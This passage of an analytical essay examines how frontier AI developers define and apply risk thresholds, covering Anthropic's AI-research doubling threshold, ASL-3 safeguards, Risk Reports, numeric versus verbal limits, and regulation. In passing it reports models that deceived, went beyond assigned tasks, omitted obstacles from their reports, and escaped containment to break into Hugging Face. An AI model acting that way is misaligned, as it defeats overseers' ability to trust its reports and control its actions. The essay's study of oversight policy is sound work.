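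Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. To keep the chance of missing a real doubling to at most 5%, it would have to act at a measured acceleration of about 1.4, while to be 95% sure before acting, it would wait for about 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, some six weeks before his article, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. If that estimate was about as uncertain as METR's, the first standard would already have required action then, but the second would not have required it even in November.

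### Crossed already, or about to be

In the same week as METR's report, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. She concluded from the published report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz quoted her conclusion and was not surprised by METR's results, which he thought described what had obviously been happening.

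The measurements alone don't firmly establish whether the pace of progress doubled. The central estimate of 1.9 makes it slightly more likely than not that the observed pace was below two, but a reasonable change of baseline reverses that. Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend because the policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic "expect[s]". Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A company whose pace has nearly doubled, and which knows of nothing to stop it from rising further, has good reason to expect a doubling. The filing's "may" is only slightly weaker than "expect".

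However, the policy doesn't specify how far in the future an expected doubling can be. Many people at AI companies have expected for years that AI would one day double the pace of research, and Anthropic presumably didn't intend their forecasts to count. Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold by November if only expectations about the next few months count, but if it has to measure the doubling first, it may need several more models before it can be sure.

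Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it decides that one has, it must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and has important redactions. METR has already done much of this work for the August report. A potentially more burdensome commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In that case, it has promised to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

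## What do developers do when the tests cannot say whether a threshold is crossed?

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for AI research. It announced this in an amendment to its S-1, filed on 10 November 2026. The decision was based on what the company expected from future models rather than on its observations of current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company had judged in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall pace.

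Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them because of Anthropic's redactions. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's forecast largely on trust, whereas they can argue about a benchmark trend.

Companies have found other ways to proceed when their tests were inconclusive. Most documented examples come from Anthropic, which logs every change to its policy and usually explains it, so they may not be typical of other developers.

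### Acting as if the threshold had been crossed

In May 2025 Anthropic activated safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which its policy required for models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. The company was not sure that any of its models could do this. It later explained that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, and that when it couldn't tell whether they had crossed them, it put the safeguards in place anyway.

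The safeguards include classifiers, which are AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays people to look for ways around the classifiers, and has tightened its security to make the model harder to steal.

Anthropic says it is in a "zone of ambiguity" about the risk from biological weapons. Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But these tests are designed to rule out risk, so passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

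Whether precaution makes sense in this zone depends mainly on its price. Suppose that safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of H if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are worth having if the chance of danger, p, satisfies

p > C / H

If safeguards cost a hundredth of the possible loss, they are worth having whenever the chance of that loss is above 1%, and a company can often be confident that it is without a good test. If the only adequate safeguard were a long halt in development that cost half as much as the loss, the company would need to know whether the chance was above 50%. An ambiguous test is therefore good enough for deciding on cheap safeguards but not on expensive ones. A company that counts only its own share of the loss will also wait for a higher chance than society would want before it adds safeguards.

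Anthropic found that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution at a reasonable cost. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. A developer that only suspects it has crossed a threshold has much less evidence to show them, and Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty had weakened its case.

Developers can also carry out a cautious decision badly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, over 11 months, the classifiers for biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges between Anthropic's models and its contractors. This was probably less dangerous than missing as many exchanges with anonymous customers, because contractors are easier to trace. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August 2026 Risk Report.

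### A buffer that nobody could measure

The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy was meant to allow for the time between tests. A model that only just set off a warning would still need about six times as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power, to become dangerous. If a company repeats its tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, a model that narrowly avoids a warning at one test would have only about two-thirds of the effective compute it needed to be dangerous by the next.

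To set such a buffer, testers have to know how quickly a dangerous ability grows. Suppose they believe that test scores rise by 10 points each time effective compute doubles. Sixfold growth is about 2.6 doublings, so they set the warning 26 points below the dangerous score. If scores actually rise by 15 points per doubling, a model gains those 26 points in 1.7 doublings, or only 3.3-fold growth. It could then go from below the warning score to the dangerous score between two tests.

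Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer in October 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a company should require. Anthropic instead promised to make the case that its models were "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It believed the risk was minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it accepted that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

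In the same log entry, Anthropic admitted that it was supposed to test its models every three months and had finished one round three days late. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. Anyone who knows the test dates can check whether the company keeps to the new interval, but outsiders have no similar way to check whether a model is sufficiently far from a threshold. Dropping the sixfold figure was more honest than pretending to apply it, but it also left Anthropic with a standard whose violation would be very hard for outsiders to detect.

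### Changing the definition

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The threshold covered only weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. By April 2026 Anthropic had conceded that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally, and in May the company rewrote it.

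To cross the threshold under the new wording, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to making such weapons. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The model would have to enable this team to design and use a weapon for which it would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

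The revision made the threshold harder to cross in one way and easier in another. A model must now be able to replace an expert rather than help one, which takes more ability. But the weapon need only be as destructive as COVID-19, so more weapons count. The first change matters more for a model that makes almost every expert somewhat more productive. Anthropic had already decided that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, and the revision made the text match that decision.

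The new definition is closer to what people fear, a well-funded group that lacks one crucial person, but it is still very hard to test. A test would have to compare a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist instead and can use only AI models from 2023. Anthropic has not published a procedure for this comparison.

In 2024, Anthropic made a similar change to its threshold for models that could complete tasks taking an expert two to eight hours. Its policy had required stronger safeguards for any model that reached the threshold. Anthropic decided these abilities weren't dangerous enough to justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that calls for more testing and faster preparation.

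These changes may well have been improvements, since a company learns about a danger by studying it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has corrected a bad definition or moved an inconvenient threshold, especially if the change comes after a model has reached the old threshold. Anthropic at least publishes the old and new wording together, so critics can see what has changed.

### From a test to a written argument

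On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold then called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to write an argument identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic wrote the argument anyway because it was uneasy about how subjective its judgement had become, and published it as a Sabotage Risk Report, a format it had piloted the year before.

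Two weeks later Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained AI R&D-4, the threshold Anthropic had found so hard to rule out. According to GovAI, the company merged its two thresholds for AI research and kept the more demanding definition, about compressing two years of progress into a single year. Anthropic also dropped its promise to make a full argument for safety once a model crossed AI R&D-4. Instead, it promised regular Risk Reports that would cover all its public models, whether or not they had crossed a threshold.

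A Risk Report combines test results with other evidence, such as how closely the company monitors its models and how they have behaved in use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misaligned models. One is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Another is that if they did, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

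A reader who wants to know the overall risk has to turn these words into numbers. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of a hidden misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is

0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%

If the words mean 8% and 55%, the chance is 3.6%. Both readings seem reasonable, but one gives more than four times the risk of the other.

Still, a written argument lets critics find the weak step. In its review of the February Risk Report, METR concluded that the evidence on automated research did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, and that it would probably have rejected it had it seen no other evidence. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* that he was at first sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld.

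Anthropic did not have to act on METR's criticism. Under the policy, outside reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of implementing the policy) decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve a report if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would be dangerous anyway.

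Outside review is compulsory in only two situations. The first is when a report is heavily redacted and Anthropic itself has concluded that the model crossed the threshold for AI research. This means that a threshold nobody can measure helps to determine when outsiders must check the company's reasoning. The second is when the trust requests a review, a power Anthropic gave it in April 2026.

Anthropic has invited reviewers before it had to, though sometimes on restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed or redacted their work. It did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments. Anthropic's redactions gave METR less freedom in its November review of AI research. Under the policy's full review process, reviewers would see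 a nearly complete report and could publish anything that wasn't confidential.

When Anthropic introduced the new system, it acknowledged another weakness, which is that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". The engineers who assessed the same ammonia plant disagreed widely even though they had the same documents. AI developers would be writing about different models, using evidence they keep secret from each other. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for independent bodies, probably set up by governments, to decide which arguments are adequate.

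### Reasons that better tests would not have removed

Ambiguous tests were only one reason for the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the move away from that implied promise the biggest change in the new policy.

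Anthropic's main justification was that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also complained that governments had become more interested in growth than in safety, and it doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

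The table lists the reasons that Anthropic and GovAI give, with a judgement about whether a perfect test would have removed each one.

| Reason for the rewrite | Would a perfect test have removed it? |
|---|---|
| Tests could not show whether models had passed a threshold | Yes |
| Competitors might not adopt the same safeguards | No |
| Governments were slow to act | Partly, since clear evidence of danger might have persuaded some |
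| One company could not achieve the strongest security | No |
| Crossing a threshold was so costly that Anthropic had a reason not to declare it | Partly, since a clear result is harder to deny |

Measurement was probably not the decisive reason. In one respect, a perfect test would have made Anthropic's position harder. If it had proved that a model needed safeguards the company could not build, Anthropic would have had to stop or publicly abandon its commitment. An ambiguous result let the company postpone that choice.

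GovAI points out that the commitment was never as firm as it looked, because a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. GovAI at first disliked the rewrite but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. It still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It also argued that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky had written that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

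*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for laws requiring risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators voluntarily.

### Who gets to decide

When a threshold comes without a measurement procedure, whoever does the measuring has to make most of the important choices, which the people who wrote the threshold would otherwise have made. In AI this is usually the developer, which often has a finished model it wants to release.

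Suppose that a model is exactly at a threshold, and that there are five equally defensible ways to analyse the evidence. Each has an even chance of putting the model above or below the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that at least one puts it below is

1 − (1/2)^5 ≈ 97%

A developer that wants to release the model can nearly always find an honest analysis that supports release. The chance that at least one analysis puts the model above the threshold is also 97%, so a developer that acts on the most worrying analysis will nearly always add safeguards. Real analyses share much of their data, so their results would agree more often than this. But near the threshold, the decision can still depend more on who picks the analysis than on the model.

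The person who writes a threshold and the person who applies it may have different incentives, even if they work for the same company. A company can easily promise strong safeguards for a level of ability that is years away. Its staff have to interpret the promise later, when a strict reading could delay a product and let competitors get ahead. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Lawmakers similarly leave interpretation to companies when they require them to assess "material" risks without defining the word.

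Developers do not always use this discretion to suit themselves. Anthropic activated ASL-3 without proof that it had to, wrote sabotage reports before its policy required them, and invited critics who then published unwelcome conclusions. In November it declared it had met the threshold for AI research, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Anthropic could have waited for more data if it had wanted to avoid the declaration.

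But these precautions were fairly easy to take. The ASL-3 safeguards did not prevent Anthropic from selling its models, and the reports mostly took staff time. The November declaration would probably have been much more burdensome under the old policy. Under the new one, it mainly commits Anthropic to security research, monitoring and outside review, and the company had already launched the security projects by April. Anthropic has also promised to delay development as needed in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such advanced models can make that argument, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. But Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either situation.

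This fits an argument GovAI attributes to Anthropic, that heavy obligations had discouraged the company from declaring that it had crossed a threshold. If so, lighter obligations should lead to more honest declarations, though each would achieve less. The November case is weak evidence for this, because a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose bad news.

Anthropic may often have given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, as Amodei writes, but none of these cases involved keeping a finished model off the market because a test was inconclusive.

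## Is an inexact number better than a threshold in words?

OpenAI withheld a model because of its test results, apparently without relying on any published number. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story, did not say which ones.

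The bar may have been an unpublished pass mark, a rule that a new model must be no worse than the last, or a judgement. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Since July, two of its models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for developers.

In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI rated it about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Jain had found poor reporting, among other faults, in GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may still have been much better than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't tell whether it met September's bar or OpenAI lowered it. They could have told if OpenAI had published both models' results and a limit, such as misleading reports on at most 3% of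 tasks, even if 3% was a badly chosen figure.

### Making a broken promise visible

Simeon Campos, who founded the nonprofit SaferAI, wants AI developers to manage risk as older industries do. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed that each developer state the maximum risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and convert that into pairs of measurable limits. For example, if a model passed a certain score on a hacking test, its safeguards would have to block at least 99% of attempts to bypass them.

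*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a SaferAI study that Campos co-wrote, gives two reasons for stating the limit. A developer that doesn't state one still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders have to infer it from the safeguards the developer chose. A stated limit also makes it obvious when the developer later relaxes it.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 is an example. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and that the final framework in August no longer contained them. Critics could point this out only because the draft had numbers. But the numbers didn't hold back the model, and xAI had offered at least one of the draft's figures only as an example, so it could say that it had broken no promise.

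xAI had also committed to sharing its test results, and it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually do so. Anyone could see that breach too, although the promise contained no number. Outsiders can catch a developer breaking a promise if they can observe whether it did the thing it promised, and a number helps only if they can also observe the quantity.

A number may add little to a threshold, as in OpenAI's most severe threshold for AI self-improvement. In the company's 2025 framework, one way to cross it was to achieve a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released it the following April. A fifth of the time from o1's preview is about three weeks if measured to o3's announcement,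 and about six if measured to its release. A company that produced a new generation every month would therefore have crossed the threshold by the release date measure but not by the announcement date measure.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its 2025 index that most of the companies' thresholds were in words. It criticised xAI's numbers because xAI had not tied them to any specific threat or safeguard. Meta's thresholds were in words, and people can argue about what "significant" means in them, but Meta made clear what it would do at each one. It would release a model that gave no significant uplift towards a catastrophe, withhold one that did, and stop developing one that could uniquely enable a catastrophe.

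Supporters of numbers also argue that a company under commercial pressure can stretch words more easily than numbers. Anthropic declined to take "significantly help" literally, but it could not have read "more than 30%" as "more than 60%" without rewriting the policy. It could still have changed how it measured the 30%.

### Stating a belief where others can attack it

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had all approved the same sentence without realizing that they disagreed about the odds.

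Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, therefore want AI developers to publish probabilities. They wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the views are their own. They object, for instance, that Anthropic left super-persuasive AI out of its commitments because people did not yet understand it well enough. They would have accepted a well-supported claim that the risk was below a stated percentage. They think developers should give a number "even if that number is itself a guess", and then update it.

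People can check such guesses when the event is common enough. Collman and colleagues write that protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) tend to collapse within days or minutes of a model's release. Suppose a developer gives each of its next ten models a 10% chance that outsiders will break its safeguards within a month, and outsiders break six. If the 10% was right and the cases were independent, the chance of six or more breaks was about one in 7,000, so the developer was badly overconfident. A developer that had only called a break "unlikely" could more easily claim bad luck.

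Nobody can score forecasts of extinction in this way, and the Frontier Model Forum considers risk estimates for advanced AI unreliable for now. Collman and colleagues reply that a good assessment of something poorly understood will show a lot of uncertainty. That is a good reason to publish an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate precise enough to compare with a threshold. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe between 0.01% and 5%, and the limit is 1%, it can't tell whether the risk exceeds the limit.

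Collman and colleagues also predict that developers' honest numbers would look reckless, and suspect that this is why developers don't publish any. They may be right, but a developer could also withhold its numbers because its staff disagree. If half of them put a risk at 2% and the other half at 0.02%, the average is about 1%, which none of them believes. Publishing only the average would hide their disagreement as much as the phrase "serious possibility" did, so the company would have to publish both estimates.

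### Why people who are distrusted use numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often adopt strict quantitative rules because outsiders distrust their judgement, not because the rules are especially accurate. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed detailed methods for comparing the costs and benefits of its dams while rival agencies, railways and electricity companies were attacking its projects. British actuaries had enough standing to refuse such rules, and in 1853 they told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace their judgement about whether a life insurance company was sound.

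AI developers who ask for room to exercise judgement are in a similar position to the actuaries, and critics who don't trust them ask for numbers. On Porter's account, critics would ask for numbers whether or not anyone could measure the quantities, so the demand shows only that trust is low. A company that supplies a number may gain trust that the measurement doesn't justify, as the American reactor study did for a few years.

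Still, distrust of expert judgement can be reasonable. A crude rule may protect the public better than an expert who profits from the decision, even if a disinterested expert would do better than the rule.

A numerical threshold can also lead a developer to work on passing the test instead of reducing the danger. Suppose a developer must keep the success rate of jailbreaks below 1%. It tries 1,000 known attacks, of which 50 succeed, and then trains the model on those attacks until only eight succeed. The measured rate is now 0.8%, but new attacks may still succeed 4% of the time. If the policy had instead required safeguards to be "robust", the developer could have done the same training and cited the same improvement. The problem comes from testing with attacks the developer already knows. An outside tester could avoid it by using a secret set of attacks, and the policy could keep its numerical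 threshold.

### Deciding now or deciding later

Legal scholars have long debated rules, such as a speed limit of 50, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, argued in 1992 that rules and standards differ mainly in when somebody decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges a particular driver.

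By this definition, whether a provision is a rule does not depend on whether it contains a number. xAI's commitment to share its test results was a rule stated in words. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress includes a number but works more like a standard, because the company waits until the question comes up to decide which evidence counts.

Kaplow showed that rules cost more to write but less to apply, so they pay off when many similar cases arise. Suppose developing a good test and choosing a cutoff costs $10 million, and assessing a model then costs $100,000 instead of $600,000 for a full investigation. Each use saves $500,000, so the test pays for itself after 20 models. If companies release 30 relevant models a year and the test lasts a year, it is worth developing. If newer models make it obsolete in six months, it will have been used on only 15, and investigating each one case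 by case would have been cheaper.

This supports Anthropic's argument that its tests change too quickly to write down in advance. But in Kaplow's analysis, rules also have the advantage of letting people find out beforehand what they must do. A developer may need a year to build stronger security, so a standard applied to a finished model comes too late. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues for setting thresholds early, and adds that decisions made without them may become ad hoc.

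Anthropic has tried a partial compromise for biological and other weapons of mass destruction. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, but it kept a list of specific worrying abilities and shared it only with selected organisations, such as the British government's AI Security Institute. Those organisations could in principle notice if Anthropic ignored the list. Publishing it could have let the public check too, but might also have helped people who wanted to build such weapons.

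OpenAI has also been moving towards case-by-case arguments. On the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. OpenAI's long-term aim is a full safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in other dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, though it acknowledged that matching their rigor would be hard.

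### How American courts treat a number that could have been different

If a US agency ever sets a numerical threshold for AI, a company may sue on the grounds that the number is arbitrary. Federal courts can strike down an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", but they have long accepted that a limit has to be set somewhere. In *WJG Telephone v. FCC* (1982), a court told the Federal Communications Commission that an agency may not choose a number without any basis. When an agency has to draw a line, though, judges will accept a figure that reflects informed judgement and isn't plainly unreasonable, even if the agency can't prove that 50 is better than 49.

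Judges examine a number more closely when the agency claims to have calculated it. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a court reviewed limits on how many newspapers and broadcasters one company could own in a city. The commission had based some of them on a "Diversity Index", which treated outlets of the same type as equally influential. As a result, a community college's television station near New York counted for more than the New York Times Company's newspaper and radio station together. The court didn't object to numerical limits as such, but it sent these back to the commission because the index gave absurd results.

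In another case, *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), an agency tried to derive a number from a rule written in words. The US Department of Agriculture required animal enclosures to be strong enough to contain the animals, and it told inspectors in an internal memo that this meant a fence at least eight feet high for dangerous ones. Patrick Hoctor, who kept lions and tigers in Indiana, had a six-foot fence. The court ruled in his favour. It held that the department could have chosen eight feet, but should have proposed the number publicly and let people comment. The department couldn't derive the number just by interpreting the regulation, because the wording supported seven and a half or nine feet equally well.

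These cases suggest that an agency would be safer defending an AI threshold openly as a judgement than deriving it from an index of doubtful validity, and that it can't rely on being able to start with a phrase like "material risk" and quietly add a number later. These limits don't apply to a company that writes its own policy. Anthropic can change a number without asking for public comment, and no judge will ask whether the new one is reasonable unless some other law makes the policy enforceable.

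### Putting a score on the policies

Several groups have graded the companies' frameworks, and they too had to choose between numbers and words. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed grades from A to F on seven criteria. It warned that many of the criteria were hard to measure objectively and that graders might struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a company could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Two researchers did the first scoring, two others reviewed it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The table shows the median for each part of the study, and what a company would score if it copied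 the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Even a company that copied every other company's best ideas would score low on setting limits, which suggests that the whole industry finds this difficult. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities, and none scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse.

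However, the study can't show that numbers make companies safer. It gave points for numerical thresholds, so companies that preferred words necessarily lost some. It also assessed whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well with a threshold set so high that a dangerous model would stay below it.

The overall percentages are also less exact than they look. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one from 25% to 50% would raise a company's total by about 0.4 points, so three such increases for OpenAI would have put it ahead of Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind the same score but Meta only 5%. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42,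 an Emirati company that came third.

Even so, publishing the scores was useful, because the graders gave their reasons. A company that disagrees with its score of 25% on a criterion can look up the passage they quoted and argue about it. The graders' general impression that most frameworks are vague would have been much harder to challenge.

### Has a number ever stopped a release?

There does not seem to be any public case of a numerical threshold stopping the release of a leading AI model. The compute thresholds in law add duties when a model passes them but don't prohibit anything. Magic's 50% threshold required better tests, and Mythos Preview passed several of Anthropic's cutoffs with no immediate consequence.

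Thresholds in words have at least led to safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework committed the company to halting development at its Critical levels, which Stelling and colleagues counted among the industry's better policies for pausing when safeguards are inadequate. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached this level, and OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, and did not attribute that decision to a capability threshold, whether in words or numbers.

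This is weak evidence against numbers, because companies have published so few. A number can also work without stopping a release. If xAI retrained a model until it met the limit of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, outsiders would see only an ordinary release.

In other fields, activities can be stopped for crossing a numerical limit. A Dutch official can refuse permission for a house because the calculated risk is above one in a million, and a bank that falls below its capital requirement may have to stop paying dividends. Someone other than the builder or the bank enforces these limits, whereas most AI developers still apply their thresholds to themselves.

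## How could a threshold be written so that its precision is justified?

A policy can justify an exact number if it also specifies how to measure the quantity and what to do when the result is unclear. Anthropic's doubling threshold specifies neither. Each remedy fixes only some of the faults, so a policy would usually need several.

### Naming the procedure and the baseline

According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. For a test score, the policy would have to name the version of the test, the scaffold, the prompts and the number of attempts. Two evaluators could then no longer disagree about whether a model had reached Magic's 50% trigger because one allowed it a single attempt at each problem and the other allowed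 three.

The policy also has to name the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, with a moving one, where each model is compared with whatever is already available. A moving baseline can allow "risk creep". Suppose a developer may release any model that makes an attack up to 20% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. If each of ten successive models makes success 10% more likely than the one before, none crosses the threshold, but together they make success 2.6 times as likely. A fixed baseline prevents this, though it may hold back a careful developer while others continue to release models.

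Evaluators who follow the same procedure may still all get a poor estimate, as Dutch consultants did with their prescribed failure rates. Whoever runs the test should also keep its questions secret, so that developers can't train their models on them.

### The burden of proof

A policy that states an error range still needs a rule for readings whose range includes the threshold. If the developer must act unless someone shows that the model is below the threshold, an inconclusive reading requires action. If the developer must act only once someone shows that the model is above it, the same reading requires no action. The guard band, which is the margin left for measurement error, sits below the threshold under the first rule and above it under the second.

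Anthropic has placed the burden of proof differently in different versions of its policy. In October 2024 it promised to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold, so the burden fell on those who wanted to carry on as before. Under its current policy, the threshold for AI research is met "if we determine" that it is, which puts more of the burden on those who want stronger safeguards. The shift is partial, because the company need only expect a doubling and find it plausible that automation caused much of it.

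The burden of proof also affects who gains from a poor measurement. If a developer must act unless it can show that its model is below the threshold, it has a reason to pay for better tests and publish the results. If it must act only after somebody shows that the model is above the threshold, it benefits from vague tests and redacted evidence.

If no test could show that a model is below the threshold, the stricter rule requires action for every model, and the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons has come close to this. An inconclusive test can justify safeguards that are easy to adopt but rarely a long halt in development, so a policy could use the stricter rule for easy actions and the looser one for disruptive ones.

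### Europe's risk tiers

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice allows companies that sign the Code to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They decide this by defining risk tiers for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be a tier that the current model has not reached. Developers must also estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

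Developers must then add a safety margin to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people manage to get around. The Code calls for an "appropriate" margin but doesn't give a size. Suppose two developers each set a tier at 50% on the same test, and both of their models score 46%. One keeps a margin of two points and finds the risk acceptable, while the other keeps eight and does not. Both could call their margins appropriate. But each developer must describe its margin in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which could compare the two and object.

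The requirement that tiers be measurable is weaker than it sounds, because developers may express their estimate of the risk itself in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must comply with the AI Act in some other way. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict access to them, as well as impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

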